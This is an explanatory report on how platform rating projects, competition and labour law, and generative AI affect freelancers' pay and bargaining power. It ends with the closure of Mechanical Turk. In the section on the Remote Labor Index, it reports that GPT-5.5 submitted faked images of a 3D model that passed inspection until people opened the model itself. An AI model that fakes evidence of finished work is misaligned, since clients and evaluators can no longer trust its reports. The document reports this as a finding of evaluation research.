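The German union IG Metall built a website called FairCrowdWork, which rates platforms, with support from other unions, including Sweden's Unionen. The project paid workers on each platform, usually about ten dollars or euros each, to answer a detailed survey on their conditions. It combined their answers into a score that gave extra weight to pay, because 600 German workers in an earlier union survey had said pay mattered most. The project also rated each platform's terms of service, which most workers accept without reading.

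Paying workers to answer surveys can bring in people with moderate opinions, as rewards do for employer reviews. But the people running FairCrowdWork still had to find willing workers on every platform and repeat the surveys as conditions changed. A score based on a few dozen answers from one year can soon be out of date.

The project's own staff say its ratings of terms of service led several platforms to review and change their terms. The detailed reviews also showed platforms that the union understood their business and was unlikely to ask for the impossible. The staff do not link the ratings to any rise in pay. Rewriting an unfair clause costs a company almost nothing, especially if the clause is seldom used, while higher pay costs money on every job.

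Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores platforms out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, working conditions, contracts, management, and workers' ability to be heard as a group. In each category, a platform earns one point for meeting a basic standard and a second if it also meets a higher one. Researchers use public documents, workers' accounts and evidence from the platforms. They give a point only when they find proof, so a platform that treats people decently but documents little can score badly.

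Before publishing the scores, Fairwork's researchers discuss them with platforms that are willing to talk, so a manager can see which missing policy would earn another point. This gives the platform a request it can grant, as the ten-a-day cap did, and a public reward for granting it. Fairwork reports that some platforms have changed their contracts or appeal procedures as a result. But a platform could adopt a written policy just to earn the point and carry on as before, and researchers would find out only by asking workers again.

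Public scores for platforms have the most influence when clients care about them. A university that buys survey answers may have to justify its choice of platform to an ethics board, so a low score is a reason to go elsewhere. A shop owner looking for a cheap logo will probably never see the score. Platforms that depend on clients like the shop owner can ignore a bad score, much as Amazon ignored the petition.

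## What the law lets freelancers do together

Employees can usually agree legally not to work below a certain wage, but freelancers who do the same may be fixing prices. Competition law bans independent businesses from agreeing on what to charge, and it counts a freelancer as a business, however small. If ten designers agree to refuse logo jobs below $200, the law treats them much like ten hotels that agree on their room rates.

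Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans price fixing in the United States, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans it in the European Union. US employees can strike and bargain collectively under the National Labor Relations Act, but Congress excluded independent contractors from that law in 1947. Dockworkers once ran hiring halls that shared out work and set rates. Irani points out that Mechanical Turk workers could have been accused of price fixing if they had tried something similar.

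US clients who overpay because of a price agreement can sue for three times their loss, and each participant is liable for the whole amount. If the designers' price floor raised the price of 300 logos by $50 each, clients could claim 3 × $15,000 = $45,000, and could collect all of it from one designer if the others had no money. Few clients would bother to sue ten scattered designers, but an association with a bank account and a published price list is an easier target.

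### From sharing rates to refusing work

The table sets out the usual position for freelancers who really are self-employed.

| What freelancers do together | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Publish what they were paid in the past | Usually lawful if the figures are old and anonymous | Usually lawful on similar terms |
| Recommend a rate | Unsettled, and risky if members treat it as binding | Can be illegal even if nobody has to follow it |
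| Agree not to work below a rate | Illegal unless the labour exemption applies | Illegal unless it is part of permitted collective bargaining |
| Refuse together to work for a client | Illegal unless the labour exemption applies | Lawful only if permitted bargaining requires it |
| Sign a petition | Lawful if it carries no threat to stop work together | Lawful on similar terms |

US agencies used to say they would not normally challenge a pay survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five contributors, none of whom supplied more than a quarter of it. The guidance covered health care, but other industries also followed it. The agencies withdrew it in 2023, so no number of contributors now guarantees that a survey is legally safe. Organisers who hide figures from small groups to protect contributors still lower their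 legal risk. The wording of entries also affects that risk, since "I charged $40 in March" reports a past price, while "I'm going up to $50 in January, who's with me?" invites an agreement.

In 2004 the European Commission fined the Belgian architects' association €100,000 for a scale of minimum fees, although the scale was only a recommendation. The leading US case, *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), began when a couple buying a house wrote to 36 other lawyers looking for a lower fee than they had been quoted. Nineteen replied, and none would charge less than the local bar association's schedule. The Supreme Court ruled that the schedule was price fixing, but relied on the fact that it was enforced by the threat of professional discipline, and left open whether a purely advisory schedule would be legal.

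A joint refusal to work can be illegal even when the cause is popular. In 1983 a group of self-employed lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC, stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. Within weeks, the city raised their fees from between $20 and $30 an hour to $35. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the lawyers had broken the Sherman Act. They could legally lobby the city together as long as they did not also jointly refuse work.

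Petitions are therefore the safest of the five. Turkopticon's petition for a cap on rejections did not concern prices, and signing it did not commit anyone to stop work. A letter asking a platform for higher pay is less clearly safe, especially if the signers then negotiate a figure or threaten to leave as a group.

### The jockeys' case and the US labour exemption

Employers quickly used the Sherman Act against unions. Twelve of the first thirteen successful lawsuits under the Act were against unions. Congress responded with the Clayton Act in 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act in 1932, which together protect labour disputes from competition law. Lawyers disagree about whether this protection, called the labour exemption, covers independent contractors.

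The most important recent case involved jockeys at Puerto Rico's only racetrack. They earned $20 a race, about a fifth of what jockeys received on the US mainland, plus a share of the prize money if they finished in the top five. After talks with the horse owners failed in 2016, 37 jockeys refused to race for three days. The owners and the racetrack sued. A district court held that the jockeys were independent contractors and so had no exemption from antitrust law, and ordered them, their spouses and their association to pay $1,190,685.

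The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and part of New England, reversed the decision in 2022. In *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico, Inc. v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc* (reproduced on FindLaw), it ruled that the exemption depends on whether the dispute is about pay for labour, regardless of the workers' formal status. The judges contrasted the jockeys with fishermen in a 1942 case, who had no exemption because their dispute was over the price of fish.

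The exemption has four conditions. The group acting must be a labour organisation, though not necessarily a recognised union. There must be a labour dispute, and the group must act in its own members' interest and not combine with groups outside labour. Freelancers who recruit sympathetic clients could break the last condition. If Rev's transcribers had planned a boycott with magazine editors, for example, they might have lost the exemption.

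In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main US competition agencies, adopted the First Circuit's view. In its *Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity*, the FTC promises not to challenge contractors who provide labour and act together for better pay or conditions. The policy excludes people who sell finished products and many highly paid professionals who run their own businesses. The statement does not bind the FTC, or clients and platforms that sue.

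The commissioners voted three to two to adopt the statement, which FTC (2025) announced as a protection for gig workers. In his dissent, Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson (2025) objected to making policy days before a new president took office. He now chairs the agency, and the law firm Proskauer reports that he favours a more tailored approach than the Biden-era commission took. In July 2026, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, still listed the statement as adopted. It appears to have survived, but the current commission may not defend it.

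An article in the Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* also disputes the legal reasoning, arguing that the FTC's theory contradicts about a hundred years of case law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the jockeys' case in 2023, so the First Circuit's ruling binds only the lower courts in that circuit. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *Antitrust & Gig Workers* described the exemption as long limited to employees and the effect of the jockeys' case as still uncertain.

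Even courts that follow the ruling could read it narrowly or broadly. According to *Avenues for Gig Worker Collective Action After Jinetes*, a comment in the *Columbia Law Review* ("jinetes" is Spanish for jockeys), the narrow reading would still leave out most gig workers, while the broad one would let them strike and bargain. The comment favours the broad reading on policy grounds.

Freelancers on marketplaces may struggle to qualify under either. In 1965 another appeals court refused the exemption to a group of horseshoers who had agreed on a price per horse. They owned their tools, set their own prices, worked for many customers and could hire helpers. A designer on Upwork fits most of that description. The FTC argues that the case does not rule out the exemption for contractors who are in a dispute over pay and conditions, but a court could easily decide that the designer is more like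 the horseshoers than the jockeys. The designer also has to show that a $200 logo is labour and not a product, which is harder than showing that a programmer's hourly work is labour. Authors who sell finished audiobooks look more like the fishermen. Mechanical Turk workers, who could not set prices at all, would have had a stronger claim.

The exemption would stop competition lawsuits, but it would not oblige a platform to negotiate or prevent it from suspending the organisers' accounts. US employees get those protections from labour law.

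Some states are trying to let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively. In 2024 Massachusetts voters approved a scheme that lets drivers unionise and bargain while remaining contractors, and in May 2026 the state certified the App Drivers Union for the whole industry, according to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*. Organisers expect the union to represent nearly 70,000 drivers, Newsday (2026) reports. The scheme relies partly on "state action immunity", a doctrine that protects anti-competitive conduct if a state clearly authorises and actively supervises it. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused that immunity to a similar Seattle ordinance, partly because Washington State did not supervise the bargaining.

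California has passed its own law for drivers, and PYMNTS summarises an argument that the law creates a state-approved cartel. *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up for Unionization* (MacDonald and Ring, 2026) reports that no court had tested these schemes by late May. They would be hard to copy for online freelancers, because a driver in Boston and the passenger are both in Massachusetts, while a designer there may have clients in thirty states and competitors in all of them.

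### What the EU permits

In a 2014 case about Dutch orchestra substitutes, the EU's highest court ruled that self-employed people are normally businesses and that their collective agreements can breach competition law. Agreements for the "false self-employed", who are contractors in name only, are exempt. The ruling left genuine freelancers little legal room to bargain collectively, so in September 2022 the European Commission published guidelines on collective agreements for people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour.

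Under the guidelines, Article 101 does not apply to collective agreements on working conditions, including pay, for three groups of freelancers:

- those who earn at least half of their annual work income from one client or other counterparty
- those who work side by side with employees doing similar work for the same client
- those who work through a digital labour platform and bargain with that platform

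A translator who earns €30,000 a year, €16,000 of it from one agency, falls into the first group. The Commission also promises not to act against agreements between other solo freelancers and clients that have ten or more staff, or annual turnover or a balance sheet above €2 million.

Freelancers must make their agreement with a counterparty. They may discuss rates and prepare a joint position if negotiations require it, but they can't just announce a minimum price to the public. The Commission assesses joint refusals to work case by case, and accepts those that are necessary and proportionate to reaching an agreement. In theory, freelancers could stop work together to make a platform negotiate over its fee. The Commission's guidelines do not oblige the platform to respond, and they bind only the Commission, not national courts.

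These rules are an awkward fit for freelance marketplaces. They cover only platforms that organise the work, not those that merely display advertisements for it. Upwork would probably qualify, because it ranks applicants, tracks hours and handles payment. But clients rather than Upwork set the price of a job such as a logo, and many of those clients are shop owners below the size thresholds. Freelancers could safely bargain with the platform over its fee or its rules on suspensions, but a minimum price for small clients would be legally risky unless the platform agreed to it, and perhaps even then.

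### The Platform Work Directive

EU Directive 2024/2831 on platform work sets rules that each member state has to write into its own law. It covers two groups, as Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. "Platform workers" have an employment relationship, while "persons performing platform work" include both platform workers and genuine freelancers. The rules on working conditions apply mostly to platform workers, and the rules on data and algorithms apply mostly to everyone performing platform work.

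The best-known provision presumes that a worker is an employee where the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise, as Fisher Phillips notes. Workers classified as employees gain the minimum wage, paid leave and other rights of employees in that country. A designer who sets prices and chooses clients would probably remain a freelancer without these rights.

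Platforms must tell genuine freelancers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and may not use their data to predict whether they will organise. If a platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons, and the freelancer can ask a person to review the decision. Freelancers can also take their ratings and reviews with them when they leave. This addresses one of the main reasons it is hard to leave a platform, although a rival site need not give imported reviews any weight.

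The provision most relevant to organising requires platforms to give people a way to contact one another and their representatives privately, through the platform or by similar means. Freelancers could use this to reach people who aren't in the national Facebook groups that many rely on now.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. It is not yet clear how many of the 27 did so, but some were far behind. Germany had published no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency. Three days earlier, the chamber representing the German states had asked the government for a bill. Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. Freelancers in a country that missed the deadline can sometimes rely on the directive against the state, but generally not against a private platform.

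### Laws that make clients pay

Freelancers can use client ratings to warn each other about clients who don't pay. A few US laws address nonpayment directly by requiring a written contract and a payment date.

| Law | In force since | Smallest contract covered |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Freelance Isn't Free Act | May 2017 | $800 |
| Illinois, Freelance Worker Protection Act | July 2024 | $500 |
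| New York State, Freelance Isn't Free Act | August 2024 | $800 |
| California, Freelance Worker Protection Act | January 2025 | $250 |

If the contract gives no payment date, the client must pay within 30 days after the work is finished. All four laws forbid retaliation against freelancers who assert their rights and let an unpaid freelancer sue for up to twice the amount owed. Jobs for the same client within 120 days count together towards the minimum.

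Many platform jobs pay too little for these laws to cover them. A job at Freelancer.com's average of $334 would reach only California's threshold. Two such jobs for the same client within 120 days, worth $668, would also reach Illinois's threshold. The average coding job, at $108, would not reach any of the thresholds. California's law also covers only certain professional services, which include translation, writing and graphic design but not programming.

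Double damages deter a client only if enough freelancers go to court. Suppose a client withholds $1,000 and would owe $2,000 in damages if the freelancer sued and won. On average, the client gains by withholding the money if the chance of that happening is below 50 per cent. If the client would also have to pay $1,000 of the freelancer's legal costs, the threshold drops to a third. Few clients can expect a third of the freelancers they cheat to sue and win. The laws may help more by requiring written terms, which freelancers can show to a platform or a small claims court.

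Evidence on enforcement comes mostly from New York City, where freelancers can complain to a city office. The office writes to the client, who has 20 days to respond. It can't order payment, but if the client ignores the letter, a court will presume the freelancer's claims are true unless the client proves otherwise. In the first year, the city counted about 260 complaints and recovered about $255,000, roughly $1,000 per complaint. The city can also sue clients who break the law repeatedly, and first did so in 2021, against the publisher of the fashion magazine *L'Officiel USA*.

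Those are small numbers for a city with hundreds of thousands of freelancers. Most clients may have begun paying on time, or most freelancers may not have known about the law or may have feared losing work if they complained. Complaint totals can't show which explanation is right or how many clients paid promptly to avoid a complaint.

To sue a client, a freelancer needs the client's legal name and address, but on an online marketplace they may know only a username and a country.

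### The 2026 platform work convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. Governments, employers and unions passed it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026) covers online and in-person work and includes the self-employed.

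Countries that ratify the treaty must promote the right to bargain collectively across the platform economy. They must also ensure that platform workers are paid in full and on time, that platforms explain deductions, and that workers can get reasons for significant automated decisions that harm them. Platform workers who are employees are entitled to any applicable minimum wage, but governments need only consider something similar for freelancers.

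De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that fundamental rights such as collective bargaining apply whatever a worker's contract says. If so, a country that ratified the treaty while prosecuting freelancers for bargaining would have to reconcile its prosecutions with the treaty. De Stefano, a labour law professor, advised the workers' side during the negotiations and had drafted a convention for the international trade union confederation, so employers may well read some clauses more narrowly. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* (2026) counts the treaty's broad scope as a win for workers, but reports that labour groups had to drop or weaken other demands.

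Several clauses allow governments to do little. They can exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where serious problems arise, and they must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A platform could use that last clause to argue against revealing how its ranking algorithm works.

The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect twelve months after the second ratification, so it can't bind any country before June 2027. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to *Mauritius* (2026), a report by BWI, an international federation of construction unions.

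### When client, platform and freelancer are in three countries

Suppose a translator in Nairobi does a €300 job for a shop owner in Berlin, through a platform based in California, and the shop owner refuses to pay. The EU directive doesn't apply, because it covers platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. California's payment law doesn't clearly apply either, since the client is in Germany and the work was done in Kenya. The translator may have a claim for breach of contract, but would probably have to bring it in Germany or wherever the platform's terms require, and a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost more than the €300 owed.

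Illinois is a partial exception. Its law defines a freelancer to include someone who works for a client in the state, so a translator abroad who was owed $600 by a Chicago company might be able to claim $1,200 there. The translator would still need to file from abroad and find a lawyer willing to wait for a fee that the court might award.

The ILO treaty addresses the problem more directly. Article 19 gives preference to the law of the country where the work is done, and Article 21 requires easy access to fair dispute resolution. De Stefano concludes from the two articles together that a platform's terms can't force workers to use a distant court at a cost out of proportion to their claim. That would help the translator if courts agreed. But Article 19 says only that local law should "preferably" apply, and governments must take contracts into account, so platforms could still defend their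 terms. Most of the treaty's duties also apply to platforms, not clients, so a Kenyan court could rule for the translator and still have no way to collect money from a shop in Berlin.

Competition law applies across borders more readily than these protections do. US law can apply to foreign price agreements that directly and substantially affect the US market, and EU law can apply to foreign agreements that affect prices in the EU. Transcribers in Kenya and the Philippines who agreed on a minimum rate for American clients could in principle break US law. Suing them would be as impractical as their claims for unpaid work, but a US platform could still cite the law as a reason not to negotiate with them.

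Platforms can also cut off all their freelancers at once. Kauffman notes that workers in more than 200 countries had about a month's notice before Mechanical Turk closed, and that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for protecting data workers. Most of the Mechanical Turk workers learned of the closure from one another. The translator in Nairobi has the best chance of getting the €300 through the platform's dispute service, which may charge a fee and follows rules the platform wrote.

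## What AI does to freelancers' bargaining position

Pay data, client ratings and petitions help freelancers only while clients need to hire someone. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, clients have often been able to get a product description or a simple logo from an AI tool in minutes, for almost nothing. This affects how many jobs clients post, what they will pay, and how they choose among applicants.

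### Which jobs clients still post

Early studies found that demand for freelance work exposed to AI fell quickly. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) cites a study of a leading freelance platform by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators came out. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that Upwork freelancers in the most exposed occupations lost contracts and earnings. According to *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that such changes appear early on freelance marketplaces because clients buy one short project at a time, while ordinary employment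 contracts adjust slowly.

In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, OpenAI and Upwork researchers Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) sorted about 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work and compared them with the jobs clients posted.

| Type of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2026 | Change in Upwork share over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
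| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.3% | down 31% |
| Data entry and transcription | 0.4% | 1.1% | down 22% |
| Graphic and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.5% | down 1% |
| Customer service and tech support | 6.5% | 1.2% | up 10% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 10.0% | up 16% |
| Mobile development | 0.2% | 7.8% | up 41% |

Clients have mostly moved away from buying the kinds of work that people do in ChatGPT. Chin and colleagues found this pattern in 43 of the 63 categories they followed from 2023 to 2025. But data entry's share of Upwork posts has dropped by more than a fifth, even though few people use ChatGPT for it. Web development lost almost two percentage points in the latest year, more than any other category, although it accounted for under half a per cent of ChatGPT conversations. Some clients in these categories may have used other AI tools.

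A category's share of Upwork posts can grow without adding jobs, because the total number of posts has fallen. Video and animation's share grew by about a third between 2023 and 2025. If the total fell by a quarter over the same period, the number of video and animation jobs stayed about the same.

Jobs that involve AI are bigger but pay little more per hour. Chin and colleagues call a job AI-related if the client asks for AI skills or tools, or wants someone to improve what an AI has produced. These jobs had fixed budgets 52 per cent higher than other jobs in the same category and month, but hourly rates only 1.5 per cent higher. Freelancers hired for them by the hour worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Someone who would have earned $600 for 30 hours at $20 might therefore earn about $860 for 42 hours. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers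 complement each other, but the small gap in hourly rates does little to promote AI skills.

AI-related jobs are also harder to price from shared data because clients more often combine tasks they rarely bought together before, such as AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Freelancers can learn little about what such a package should cost from a spreadsheet of past rates for "video editing".

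### The Remote Labor Index

AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, can now do some whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance work. It contains 240 projects from 358 Upwork freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. A person needed a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the projects were worth about $600 each on average, going by the totals in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article on the index.

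In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Fable 5 did so on 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Changes to the tests also contributed to the rise, alongside better models. In the July tests, a second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, while the other models could spend $50. The projects are not a cross-section of what clients post, so the latest score does not mean that AI could do 41 per cent of the jobs on Upwork. AI also failed to complete most of the test projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects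 of an employee.

Even an unreliable agent can limit what clients will pay. Suppose one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a client whose attempt fails hires a freelancer for F. Trying the agent first costs c + (1 − s)F on average, which is less than F whenever

F > c/s

A client who knows this will pay a freelancer no more than c/s, the cost of an attempt divided by the agent's success rate. At Fable 5's July success rate of 16.1%, with the full $150 spent, the limit was about $930. The average project price was $600, so hiring a person straight away was usually cheaper. At the November rate and the same cost, the limit would be about $363, and trying the agent first would save money on an average project. The cost of an attempt may fall too. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a lower price than for the previous version.

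This calculation leaves out checking. If checking whether the agent had succeeded took $100 of the client's time, the limit would rise to 250/0.413, or about $605, and the advantage would disappear. Clients can't yet leave the checking to another AI. In the July tests, AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times as highly as people did. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model, and people could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself.

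### The bargaining formula with an AI alternative

In the formula w = o + b(A − o), the AI alternative lowers A, the most a client will pay. In the earlier example, a job is worth 100 to the client, the freelancer's outside option is 20, and b is 0.5, so pay is 60. If an AI attempt costs 20 and works half the time, the client will pay the freelancer at most 20/0.5 = 40, the average cost of getting the job done with AI, and pay falls to 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30.

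Bargaining tools also become less valuable. The table shows what happens if better pay data raise b from 0.5 to 0.6. In the last column, the AI can't do the freelancer's part but makes the finished project more valuable.

| | No AI alternative | AI can do the job for 40 | AI makes the freelancer's part worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the client will pay | 100 | 40 | 150 |
| Pay if b = 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 85 |
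| Pay if b = 0.6 | 68 | 32 | 98 |
| Gain from the tool | 8 | 2 | 13 |

A petition that raised b for everyone on a platform would lose value in the same way. If the campaigner's expected gain in the earlier example fell from 5 cents to a quarter of that, they would have even less reason to give up two hours.

Client ratings hold up somewhat better. If they raise the freelancer's outside option from 20 to 30, pay rises by 5 whether the client's limit is 100 or 40. But every client with similar work can use the same AI, so ratings can't help the freelancer find one who will pay more than 40 for it. Moving to another kind of work may help more. Yiu, Seamans and Raj, cited by Chin and colleagues, found that freelancers exposed to AI bid outside their old fields and on higher-value contracts, though specialised experience limited how far they could move. Knowledge at Wharton also describes how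 ChatGPT's release changed the way freelancers compete for jobs.

Clients who believe AI can do a job can push down the pay for it, even if the AI would fail. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. Of these, 21 used AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance jobs. One, who did search engine optimisation and social media marketing, described clients who offered less and explained, "I can do this with AI, too." In the example, a client who thinks the AI always works will pay at most 20, which leaves nothing to bargain over. A freelancer who can show that it fails half the time could still get 30. Freelancers could therefore benefit from sharing records of how often AI drafts need repair, along with their rates.

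The interviews also show how a shared price can collapse. One freelancer recalled an unwritten rule that nobody in his community would design a logo for less than $5, but people were now charging $1 to $3. He first blamed newcomers who undercut the rest, then AI and template sites such as Canva. He left design for academic writing, although writing is one of the fields where clients have cut back most. Only three of the 30 freelancers described price pressure directly, and most of the 30 were young students whom Hasan found through personal contacts and Facebook groups, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

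Falling prices also make old pay data less reliable. If the going rate drops from $20 to $14 in a year, the median of that year's entries may still be about $17, and a freelancer who asks for that much could lose the job. A median from a shorter period would be more current but based on fewer entries.

### Proposals that no longer set applicants apart

Freelancers who do better work can ask for more pay, but only if clients know their work is better. Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal was one way to show this. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to judge how closely each proposal for a Freelancer.com coding job matched the job post. Improving the match by one standard deviation raised a freelancer's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Freelancers who put more effort into their proposals were also more likely to complete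 the job. After ChatGPT, clients valued tailored proposals far less, and a good proposal no longer predicted good work.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a tailored cover letter with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only some paying members could use the tool, and clients couldn't see who had used it. Nearly two-thirds of those members tried it, and it wrote about one letter in six.

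After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the client fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters that freelancers wrote without the tool. The correlation between replies and reputation, the platform's own score for past work, rose by 22 per cent as clients turned to a signal that AI could not produce in a few seconds.

Losing that signal should hurt the best freelancers most. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals gave clients no information. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average pay fell by 5 per cent. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when clients could judge only by price and past record. The past record was a poor guide, because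 everything visible on a profile explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

Cui and colleagues found no change in bids or pay after the tool appeared. The simulation's 5 per cent drop in pay is still only a prediction, and both results can be true. The simulation removes all information from proposals, whereas many freelancers were already using ChatGPT when the tool arrived, and letters kept some of their value.

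Workers' written reviews of clients could lose value in the same way. Turkopticon's readers used comments to decide whether to trust a score, but AI can now write a convincing comment about a job that never happened.

### Less weight on skill, more on price

The shift towards price appears to have continued. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win per quarter, using the freelancer's self-description, education and experience, Upwork reputation, and hourly rate. They then calculated how much each kind of information added to the prediction, and compared how this changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations that AI could largely do, such as translation, and in occupations not exposed to AI, such as audio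 production.

In the occupations most exposed to AI, the contribution of the three kinds of information about skill fell by 7.8 per cent relative to unexposed occupations, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 per cent. By the last year of the data, the fall was 10.1 per cent and the rise was 1.8 per cent. The contribution of reputation, one of the three kinds, fell about as much as those of the other two.

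Part of this drop follows from how it was measured. The contributions add up to predicted demand, and demand for the most exposed freelancers fell by about 7 per cent. If clients want fewer translations, a profile that identifies its owner as a translator predicts fewer contracts, even if clients still choose the best translator.

Freelancers with strong profiles win more contracts than those with weak ones, but in the last year this gap narrowed by about 10 per cent more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers by about 8 per cent. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, that shift was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence that clients now care more about price comes mainly from recent data.

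This seems to contradict what Cui and colleagues found about reputation, but they studied which applicants clients contacted over a few months in 2023. Clients may have relied on reputation when cover letters first stopped being useful, then given it less weight as AI made everyone's work more alike. Siddiq and Zhang also saw the profiles only as they were in March 2026, though they reconstructed each freelancer's reputation for each quarter.

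Pay data is less useful to freelancers if clients compare mostly on price. A freelancer who charges $15 and learns that others charge $25 then has less room to raise the rate, even with 200 good reviews.

AI's effect on newcomers is less clear. The least able workers gain in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but new freelancers aren't necessarily less able, and clients who rely on reputation will tend to pass over people who have none. Siddiq and Zhang included only people who had won a contract in 2022, so their data don't cover later arrivals. Several of Hasan's interviewees thought beginners were the worst hit. Hasan suggests tracking the share of jobs that go to new accounts, which would show directly how newcomers are faring.

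### Work that AI cannot do, and work that checks it

Freelancers gain bargaining power if AI makes their part of the work more valuable. In Hasan's interviews, a web developer described clients who built 60 or 70 per cent of a software project with AI tools, got stuck and needed a fairly senior developer to finish it. That developer can charge for rescuing the project, which is worth more to the client than starting again. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, Stephany (2026) also expects freelancers with complex expertise to adapt better than those who sell standard services.

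The value of checking depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much a mistake costs. Suppose an AI's draft is worth 100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and it is right half the time. Someone who can find and fix every error adds 50 on average. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the same person adds only 10, and they won't take the job if they can earn 20 elsewhere. But if each error would also cost the client 400, as it might in a contract or a medical leaflet, the checker still adds 0.1 × (100 + 400) = 50. Checking AI is therefore likely to remain good work for longest where errors are expensive.

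Demand for some of this work is growing. Software testing's share of Upwork's job posts rose by 0.6 percentage points in the latest year, and contract law's rose by 0.5, although Chin and colleagues don't separate jobs that check AI's work from other jobs.

Higher demand has not guaranteed higher pay. Rajpal, drawing on interviews with freelancers, reports that clients pay less for correcting AI output than they used to pay for original work. Translators experienced this earlier, when agencies began sending them machine translations to correct for lower pay. Suppose a translator earned $100 for a text that took five hours, or $20 an hour. If the agency now pays $60 to correct a machine translation and the job takes four hours, the translator earns $15 an hour. Errors in fluent text are hard to spot, so the time saved can be too small to make up for the lower pay. *From Producing to Validating*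 is a position paper and gives no figures for the pay gap, but its account is consistent with the small difference in hourly rates for AI-related jobs.

Pay data may be most useful here. If translators recorded how long corrections took, they could show agencies, for example, that a 40 per cent discount reflected only a 20 per cent saving in time. Such records would also help freelancers like those in *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), who had learned new skills by working with AI but struggled to prove them to clients.

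### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. It had stopped accepting new customers about a month before announcing the closure, which some workers took as a warning. In late August it put a yellow banner on the site, though only some people saw it. According to Kauffman, it emailed workers on 27 August, two days after the news broke, to thank them and ask them to update their payment details.

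Amazon said only that it regularly evaluated its services and had decided to close Mechanical Turk after "an assessment". Its notice did not mention AI, although TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* links the closure to AI. Krista Pawloski, the Turkopticon organiser, told reporters that the site had been declining for years, that Amazon seemed to spend less on maintaining it, and that newer companies had entered the market. AI may have contributed. In a 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland, 46 per cent of the workers surveyed had used AI to do their tasks, which gave clients who wanted human answers a reason to go elsewhere. But there was still demand from insurance and travel companies, which were using the site and had to find replacements.

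Workers lost their income and the approval rates they had spent years protecting. A person with 10,000 approved tasks and a 99 per cent rate had to start again on any other site. Pawloski said some people were still working there almost full-time.

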